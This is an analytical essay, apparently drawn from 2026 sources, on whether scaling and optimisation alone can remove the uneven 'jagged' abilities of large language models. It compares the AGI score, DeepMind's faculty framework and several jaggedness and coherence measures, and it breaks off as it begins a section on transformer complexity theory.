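# Can scaling and optimisation alone give AI systems balanced general intelligence?

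## What the dispute is about

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models. These neural networks learn to predict text, and often images and sound, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out work. They can help with advanced mathematics yet do poorly on tasks that most people find easy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from an earlier bound of 240, according to Computertrends' *OpenAI vydává GPT-6 Astra*, a Czech account of the company's announcement. A month later, researchers published the model's results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of what people take in at a glance, such as whether a vehicle will fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra at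 its highest setting for reasoning effort.

Newer models have changed the pattern but not ended it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra as the world's best model for scientists. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put nine models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot that same month. GPT-6.2 Astra came first and could play a toy piano, but none of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine.

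Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024 and contrasted it with human abilities, which tend to rise together from birth to adulthood, as The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* recounts. People have strengths and weaknesses too, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, count a model as jagged only where its peaks and valleys differ from the typical human ones. The opposite would be balanced general intelligence: adequate ability in every main area of human cognition, with no area near zero. (The next section deals with ways to measure it, an "AGI score" among them.)

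The dispute is about what causes the unevenness. A model's architecture is its fixed design, which determines what it computes in one pass, what it can store and which parts change with experience. Scaling means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training data or more computing power without changing the method. Optimisation means improving how a given design learns, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the first round of training. A failure that persists despite any amount of scaling and optimisation is an architectural limit, which only a different design can remove.

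### How a transformer works

Today's large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary text, tokens are words or pieces of words, but they can represent almost anything that can be written as a sequence of symbols. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains a small model on the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles around a grid. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first sixteen tokens of a sequence record the starting board, and each later token gives the next tile to move. A model that predicts the next token is therefore in effect choosing the next move.

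Training consists of a very large number of these predictions. For each one, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, the step that relates a token to the others. From every vector the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each token j before it and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

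w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. The output is the sum of the values v_j, weighted by those proportions. In "the key to the cabinets is missing", attention can give "key" more weight than "cabinets", which makes "is" more probable than "are". A small network then processes each position separately, and the result is the input to the next layer.

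A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of consecutive steps to produce its next token whether the question is trivial or very hard. It can perform more steps only by producing more tokens, because each token starts another pass that can draw on what the model has written so far. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and uses them to produce the answer.

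A model's parameters, also called weights, stop changing when training ends. The Transformer newsletter article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes them as "frozen in time". Any information a model uses beyond what it learned in training has to fit into its context window, the text, images and sound that it can use at one time. When the window fills up, some of its contents have to be removed. OpenAI says its coding tool Codex used to summarise the session so far, and each summary could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes from one window to the next and search older windows. This lets the system retain more information, but its weights still don't change during the job.

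### What the scaling law predicts

The case for scaling rests partly on a regularity that researchers have measured. In the form that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, it reads:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average prediction error on text that the model did not see in training, measured as the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. A, B, a and b are positive constants, which researchers estimate from many training runs. The term A/N^a is the extra error from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra error from having finite data.

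If a is 0.3, close to the values in that work, ten times as many parameters halve the first penalty and a hundred times as many cut it to a quarter. The gains are smooth and predictable, but each requires a larger increase in parameters than the last. Enlarging the model alone doesn't reduce the data penalty, so developers increase both model size and the amount of training data.

The law predicts only an average, not any particular ability. Suppose that one token in a million depends on some skill, and that a model without the skill gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand. Perfect mastery of the skill would lower L by ln(1000)/1,000,000, or about 0.000007, which is far too little to see on a scaling curve. A skill that leaves no trace in the text, such as the grip needed to lift a wet plate, does not affect L at all. Researchers usually take E to be the unpredictability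 of language itself, but if there were some part of language that no transformer of any size could learn, the resulting error would also stay constant, and fitting the curve could not separate the two.

Researchers disagree about whether abilities improve as smoothly as L falls. Morris and colleagues cite work from 2022 on abilities that nobody could have extrapolated from smaller models, and a reply from 2023 that such jumps are artefacts of the scoring. Scoring can make steady progress per token look like a sudden new ability. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model with 80% accuracy per token succeeds about 11% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy succeeds about 60% of the time.

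In a January 2026 paper, summarised in an essay on the economics site Econlib, the economist Joshua Gans models how scale might affect the unevenness of AI abilities. He pictures knowledge as a landscape with some known points, and scale as adding more points to the same area. The average gap between points shrinks, but gaps remain, and users land in wide gaps more often than a count of gaps would suggest because wide gaps cover more ground. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure any actual system, but it shows that average performance can improve while surprising errors persist.

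### The bitter lesson and Moravec's paradox

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the scaling side its best-known argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building human expertise into their programs, and that general methods that use more computation keep overtaking those programs. In chess, brute-force search on special hardware beat programs full of chess knowledge. Econlib adds two later cases. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings, and in computer vision, features learned by networks displaced hand-designed ones.

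This is a strong record, and an article in Transformer about people betting against scaling concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But Sutton's lesson supports general methods over hand-built knowledge, without supporting the transformer over other general methods. Progress in vision needed a new kind of network as well as more computing power, and the transformer was itself a change of architecture. Someone can accept everything in Sutton's essay and still want to replace the transformer with a different general-purpose learner.

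The observation on the other side dates back to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that tasks easy for people are hard for machines. As Morris and colleagues put it, high-level reasoning turned out to need relatively little computation, while low-level perception needed a great deal. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems difficult only because people are not very good at it.

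The pattern is still visible. In the humanoid test, all nine models earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, GPT-6 Astra also struggled with precise handling on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, but did very well at tasks that call for "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number.

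Moravec's paradox is a weaker argument against scaling than it looks, though, because it concerns how much computation a skill needs. This implies that AI systems should acquire perception and movement late and with a great deal of computation, but that they should still acquire them. Some recent results suggest that this is happening. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how GPT-6 Astra, a general model, briefly led RoboDojo ahead of specialised robot models. However, the ranking depended heavily on the mix of tasks, and the model paused for seconds before each movement. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 on the humanoid test, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, scored 71.0.

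### Two readings of "scaling alone"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "alone". On a narrow reading, it allows only more parameters, data and computing power, with next-token prediction as before. On a broad reading, it allows anything that developers build on a trained transformer, including reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning, tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and files where the system keeps notes. "Scaling and optimisation" falls between the two, because it includes reinforcement learning but not, strictly, the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs it on a task.

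The difference can decide the answer, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the goal by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model: 62.7% with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that it can reuse earlier work. Someone who counts the harness as part of the system will say that a transformer has nearly mastered the test, while someone who wants the ability to come from the model will cite the lower score. On the strictest narrow reading, even 62.7% is too high, because GPT-6 Astra also reasons in writing before it acts. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this model.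 Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* counters that the better harness is proprietary and that ARC Prize does not regard a full score as proof of AGI.

The narrow reading is the only one that the scaling law covers, and it isolates what size contributes. The case for the broad reading is that people do sums on paper and look things up. Morris and colleagues accordingly separate the "model layer" from the "system layer", where tools and interfaces count. But if the broad reading allows any software around the model, engineers can add a missing ability by hand, and the claim that transformers are enough becomes very hard to refute. It also stops being Sutton's claim, because he warned against hand-built knowledge.

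### Three explanations of the unevenness

One explanation is that the architecture is at fault. A fixed number of layers limits how much a model can work out before it writes anything, and frozen weights keep it from learning as it works. Vision may have a similar limit. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which uses images that people have to look at repeatedly, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% overall and zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. The researchers tried every available reasoning setting. A Russian news report on the Sixth Sense test, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), attributes 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to perception and only 5% to faulty logic. It says Scale Labs, one of the test's developers, concluded that more reasoning cannot make up for architectural limits in machine vision. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because longer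 reasoning is not the same as more parameters or more visual training, and a model with a sound design but poor visual training would fail in the same way.

Another explanation for AI's uneven abilities is what developers train models on and what they reward. The top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) attributes this partly to online photographs of clocks, which tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten, so a model can memorise the pictures without learning how to tell the time. Rewards make abilities more uneven still. Karpathy says in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models improve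 faster at code and mathematics than at writing or consulting.

The remaining candidate is the tools and interface around the model. R&D World reports that after ChatGPT's voice mode made up a time for a mile run that had lasted seconds, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Better software does not fix everything, though. On the Sixth Sense test, letting models manipulate the images narrowed the gap between them and people but did not close it.

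These explanations can all be true of different failures, or even of the same one, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | As models grow on the same recipe | What removes the failure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The failure stays, or comes back on longer versions of the task, in every model of that design | A different design | A later transformer copes at every length without outside help |
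| Training data and targets | Well-covered, checkable skills pull ahead and the others lag | New data or rewards for the same design | Heavy training on the skill leaves the failure in place |
| Tools and interface | Little changes while the tool is missing | New software around the same weights | The failure persists with every suitable tool attached |

An occasional error is poor evidence for the strict architectural claim. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, including a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many had no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and reached 100% when allowed four tries. When they had to solve all four variants of a task every time, the average fell to 85.8%. Perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Rojas (2026), in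 *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the largest groups as mistakes about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A model that sometimes gets the mugs right can do the necessary computation but lacks consistency, which better training might supply.

Progress over time is hard to interpret. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant gains on the exam over six months. But Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May and June 2026, and did not filter them against later models. A new release may also combine a larger network, new data, new rewards and a new harness, and developers seldom disclose enough to separate their effects. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In one that Laurente-Ticong describes,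 Robocurve had the same model, GPT-6-series Astra, stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, first with the original control software and then with a version that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. Successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

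## What would count as balanced general intelligence

Judging whether an AI system has balanced general intelligence requires a list of the abilities that matter, a standard for each, and a rule for combining the results. The rule matters because a system that excels in nine areas and fails completely in the tenth can look nearly complete or badly deficient, depending on how the results are combined. The most detailed proposals take their list of abilities from research on human intelligence.

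### Where the list of abilities comes from

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give a large set of tests to many people and measure how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. Suppose people who remember word pairs well usually also remember stories well, but both scores correlate only weakly with how quickly they can find a letter on a page. Factor analysis would then group the two memory tests under one underlying ability and the letter search under another.

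A century of this work has produced a hierarchy with three levels. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) counts dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as inductive reasoning, and about 16 broad ones in the middle, such as working memory. The top level is the general factor, the single dimension that best summarises scores that all rise and fall together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) calls CHC theory the best-validated model of human cognition and notes that almost all major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s.

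The method detects only abilities in which people differ, so it can miss important abilities that machines lack. Almost any healthy adult can say at lunch what they had for breakfast, so a question about breakfast would be useless in an ordinary intelligence test, but a system that couldn't answer it would lack something important. The correlations between human abilities may also not hold in machines. A person who can do calculus can nearly always count the people in a photograph, while a model may be able to do only the calculus. CHC theory provides a well-tested list of human abilities, but a machine that acquires some of them won't necessarily acquire the rest.

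### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include the CHC researcher Kevin McGrew, define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. They adapt the CHC abilities into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, with equal weights so that breadth comes first. The AGI score is the sum, and 100% would mean AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

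| Domain (10% each) | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others think, adapting to feedback | 0% | 7% |
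| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, events and procedures | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
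| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Another ten came from vision and hearing, where the graded version of GPT-4 had no ability. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. This pattern is consistent with an architectural limit in memory, but two models from one company are weak evidence.

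GPT-5's scores were also uneven within domains. In hearing, it earned all four points for transcribing speech and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. It could produce ideas and words fluently from its existing knowledge, but scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. In reasoning, it had full marks for deduction and planning and none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. The memory storage tasks include recalling yesterday's conversation or applying a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. Notes and searchable chat histories can only work around the gap in memory storage.

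Physical skills don't count towards the score. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can try the tasks on a model by hand and supplement them with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from becoming outdated, but it also leaves much to the grader's judgement. GPT-4 received zero out of two for theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people know and believe. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites 2024 work by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 models equalled or beat people on most tasks in a broad theory-of-mind battery, and other work from that year in which performance dropped substantially once researchers reworded the questions. So one model can get nearly opposite grades for the same ability, depending on which tasks the grader picks and how they are worded.

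In August 2026, the summary on the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still gave only the total scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a full profile of a 2026 model using this scale, so GPT-5's 57% can't be used as an estimate for GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

### Comparison with a human sample

The well-educated adult in this definition is hypothetical, not based on people who took the tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)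 and executive functions such as planning and switching between ideas. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

The two lists overlap, but some systems would score differently on each. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation, so a model that cannot grasp a plate would lose marks on their list but not on the other. They do not count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they still want evaluators to measure it.

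Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally from private test sets so that the answers cannot have leaked into its training data. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

By this standard, a system that beats the median person on nine faculties but falls below the median on the tenth still has a significant cognitive weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system that beats the median on all ten should do well in many of them. The most demanding profile is the 99th percentile on all ten, where the system would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

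Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties, because half of the sample fails on each one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would pass. A system could therefore fail this test of balance even if its abilities were no more uneven than those of most adults.

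The framework also deliberately sets no conditions on how a system does what it does. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose which parts of it are the model. This is close to the broad reading of "scaling alone", and they acknowledge that a better harness would then make the same model count as more intelligent. Tools can also change which ability a test measures. For example, a system that looks up a historical date online demonstrates search rather than memory. To partly address this, they would give the people in the sample the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues instead prefer tests of the underlying ability to tasks that a system might solve by a compensating strategy.

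The DeepMind framework is still a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the paper reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Skill, or the ability to acquire it

Both lists mainly record what a system can already do. In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it from the start), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition.

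Suppose two programs become equally skilled at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, unless its designers had written a strategy for the game into it. A program also rates as more intelligent if the game is very different from anything it has encountered before.

Scaling looks less impressive by this measure. A developer could, in principle, collect training data for every weak domain until the AGI score reached 100%. The system would then be balanced in what it can do, but it might learn new things no faster than before. It is hard to compare a language model's learning speed with a person's, though, because the result depends on what counts as experience. A model that picks up a puzzle from three examples is still a very inefficient learner if everything it read in training counts,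 but it may be as fast as a person if only the three examples count, since people also start with priors, which come from a long evolution. The skill lists include some tests of learning, such as the adaptation task on which GPT-5 scored zero, but adaptation is worth only one point in a hundred.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the choice between these standards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied five families of definition to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychometrics, skill acquisition or levels of capability did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive for lack of evidence that the systems replace workers. One person did all the scoring.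 The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so a newer model might do better under some definitions, but the choice of definition would still matter unless the model satisfied all of them.

### A number for unevenness

Morris and colleagues try to measure imbalance directly. They express a model's result x on each task i as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average, and cap it at a limit C, for example 3:

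z_i = max(−C, min(C, (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i))

Here μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation on the task. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores over all N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − z̄)² )

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On AIME, the human mean is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41%, against a human mean of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, (1.99 + 1.02)/2, which is 1.50 when calculated from the unrounded z-scores. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so J falls to 0.91.

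Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. Taken at face value, it shows the newer model to be both better on average and smoother, which would fit poorly with their remark that jaggedness is a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods. The calculation also compares the model with experts on the mathematics task but with people in general on the puzzles. If the comparison were with people in general on both, the model's mathematics score would probably hit the cap of 3, and J would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

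Some of the fall in J is built into the method. A perfect AIME score gives a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57, so J approaches 0.47 as a model masters both tests, regardless of its other abilities. The cap has a similar effect. If a model is 5 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above them on another, the cap lowers both scores to 3 and reduces J from 3.5 to zero. Morris and colleagues use the cap to prevent one wildly superhuman skill from outweighing everything else, but it also means that J will decline once a model is far above people on every task, even if its abilities remain very uneven.

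J also doesn't measure the level of ability. A system that is equally bad at everything gets a perfect score of zero, so balanced general intelligence requires adequate ability as well as a low J. The score also depends on which tasks are included. J could cover the ten to twenty broad abilities of a cognitive theory, the 232 work activities in the US government's occupational database or the roughly 14,000 skills in its European counterpart.

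People are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues measure from the human average. This allows for tasks that everybody finds harder, but the average person in their formula has a z-score of zero on every task and so is more even than any real individual. It is fairer to compare the models with real individuals. If two tests correlate at 0.5 among people and the scores follow a normal distribution, a person's J on those tests averages about 0.4. On these assumptions, about 7% of people would exceed Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, so its profile would be unusual but recognisably human. Only about 0.3% would exceed the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50.

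### Whether strengths can make up for a zero

GPT-5 loses ten points on the AGI score because it cannot store any new memories, and it would lose the same number for being extremely slow. Reynolds objects that these failures are not equivalent, because a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds argues that equal weights are a strong claim that every domain matters equally, and that evaluators should give more weight to abilities that are central to the others. Researchers cannot ethically switch off a person's working memory to see what else fails, so Reynolds estimates centrality from how closely each ability correlates with the general factor of intelligence in people, and from a judgement about which abilities depend on which.

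The resulting illustrative weights run from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Memory storage gets 7%, less than before, while the domains in which GPT-5 does best get more, so its score surprisingly rises from 57% to 64%. No other choice of weights would fully meet the objection either. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remainder equally, GPT-5 would still score 44% with no lasting memory. Increasing an ability's weight lowers the score of a system that lacks it, but the system can still earn points elsewhere as long as the other domains carry any weight.

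Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once, because a single test can't distinguish a lasting ability from one that disappears when the session ends. Reynolds proposes teaching the system something, testing it immediately, and then testing it again in new sessions after one, three and seven days, with no notes or tools. The retention index is the average of the later scores divided by the first. A system that scored 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20% would have an index of (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5. Reynolds suggests that people might keep about 85% after a day and 70% after a week on some memory tasks, though these are rough guides and not measurements from the proposed test.

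Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains of the AGI score and changes the rule for combining them. With each domain score s_i on a scale from 0 to 100, the generalised mean is

M_p = ( (1/n) Σ_i s_i^p )^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and strengths offset weaknesses point for point. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the score of the weakest domain. Fourati also averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls the result the area under the curve. In his calculation, GPT-5 has an ordinary average of 58, one point more than the published 57, a geometric mean of 16 and an area under the curve of 24. GPT-4 scores 27, 0 and 7 on the same three measures.

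The argument for this rule is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and lasting knowledge needs storage, so the weakest part may limit the whole, like a narrow stretch of pipe. But the figure of 16 is less solid than it looks. GPT-5's score for storage is zero, and a product that includes zero is zero, however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, a floor, which he sets at 0.000001. GPT-5's other nine scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their product is about 7.26 × 10^15. If e is the floor, the geometric mean is

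(7.26 × 10^15 × e)^(1/10) ≈ 38.6 × e^(1/10)

so that the answer depends directly on a number that nobody measured:

| Value used in place of zero (on the 0–100 scale) | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 15 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 5 | 45 |

The published 16 fits a working-memory score of 50 instead of 40, together with a floor of 0.0001 on the 0–100 scale used here (one millionth on a 0–1 scale). The higher working-memory score would also explain the 58. A larger floor is easy to defend, because the published grades come in whole percentage points, each worth 10 on a domain's 0–100 scale, so a system graded zero in a domain could still have a small amount of ability there. A floor of half a step would be 5. The area under the curve also depends on the floor, and rises to about 36 with a floor of 1.

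Fourati supports the lower figure of 24 by noting that it is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is not strong evidence, because the tests measure different things on unrelated scales, and newer models have since nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. Applying the weighted geometric mean within a domain raises another problem. It cuts GPT-5's reasoning score from 70, the ordinary average, to 19, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. Fourati concludes that the domain scores are inflated, but it is just as reasonable to conclude that the method gives a low score whenever abilities are divided finely enough for one of them to score zero.

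The idea behind the measure still holds, because improving the weakest ability can matter more than improving the strongest. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54.

Human cases complicate even that idea. Someone blind from birth might score zero on visual processing, and no sensible definition would deny that person general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a machine, too, may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A harder case is Henry Molaison, whom Scoville and Milner described in 1957. After brain surgery he could form almost no new lasting memories, yet his IQ was 112. His reasoning survived, contrary to what a strict bottleneck theory would predict, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A near-zero score in one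 domain can leave most other abilities intact and still prevent someone from managing alone, and an average of either kind hides one of these two effects.

### Is human-like balance the right target?

Two recent critiques reject the whole approach, for nearly opposite reasons. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, thinks ability profiles demand too little. Bakshi's paper lists 23 structural constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's internal symbols connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. For an AI researcher, this concerns what a model's tokens refer to. An anthropologist would add that people build concepts through bodily experience. A lawyer would add that an agent cannot be a witness if its words aren't connected to a shared world, and an economist would add that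 markets need representations of real conditions.

Bakshi argues from this that the constraints belong to different levels of description, none of which reduces to another, so neither scaling nor any single change of architecture can produce AGI. He borrows here from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that the categories of one science can be realised in many ways at the level below. Money, for example, can consist of coins, paper or entries in a database, so there is no law of physics about money as such.

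That premise doesn't support the conclusion. Physics has no concept of money, but physical events still bring money about, and changes at a lower level can likewise produce an irreducible property. If general intelligence can be realised in many ways, a large transformer might be one of them. Bakshi's warning that a high score on available tests shows little about requirements that none of them covers is more useful. Bakshi also concedes that some of the 23 constraints may turn out to be reducible or solvable, and that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to distinguish what any such intelligence needs from what people happen to have.

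Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that it is a mistake to treat people as the model of generality. They say that evolution fitted humans to a narrow set of problems, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other people, who play it badly. They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to surpass people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's approach, although they reject his use of human-like generality as a reference point.

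Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

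They are right that human abilities do not cover every possible task, but the AGI score doesn't require them to. It compares a system with an educated adult in ten areas, and that comparison would mean the same without the word "general". They also argue from the "no free lunch" theorem, but this argument has the same weakness. According to the theorem, no learning method beats all others on average across every possible problem. Most of those problems have no structure, whereas the ten areas form a small, highly structured set that a single brain already manages.

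Their case is stronger as an argument about engineering priorities, since a system could be very useful even if it were worse than a child at rhythm or recognising faces. But replacing balance with adaptability still requires a list. Evaluators have to choose the new tasks on which to compare two systems' speed of learning, and someone has to say what is important before they can judge whether a system can learn "anything important".

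## What proofs about transformers do and do not rule out

A proof could be the best evidence for an architectural limit, provided that the theorem really concerns the architecture and its conditions hold for real tasks. It can cover every model of a given design, including those nobody has built yet. Someone who believes in scaling can always answer a poor test score by saying that the next model will do better, because the score describes only the models tested.

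### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Researchers usually compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path, which determines how many steps must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. For longer inputs, the number of gates may grow up to a fixed power of the input length, but the limit on depth stays the same.

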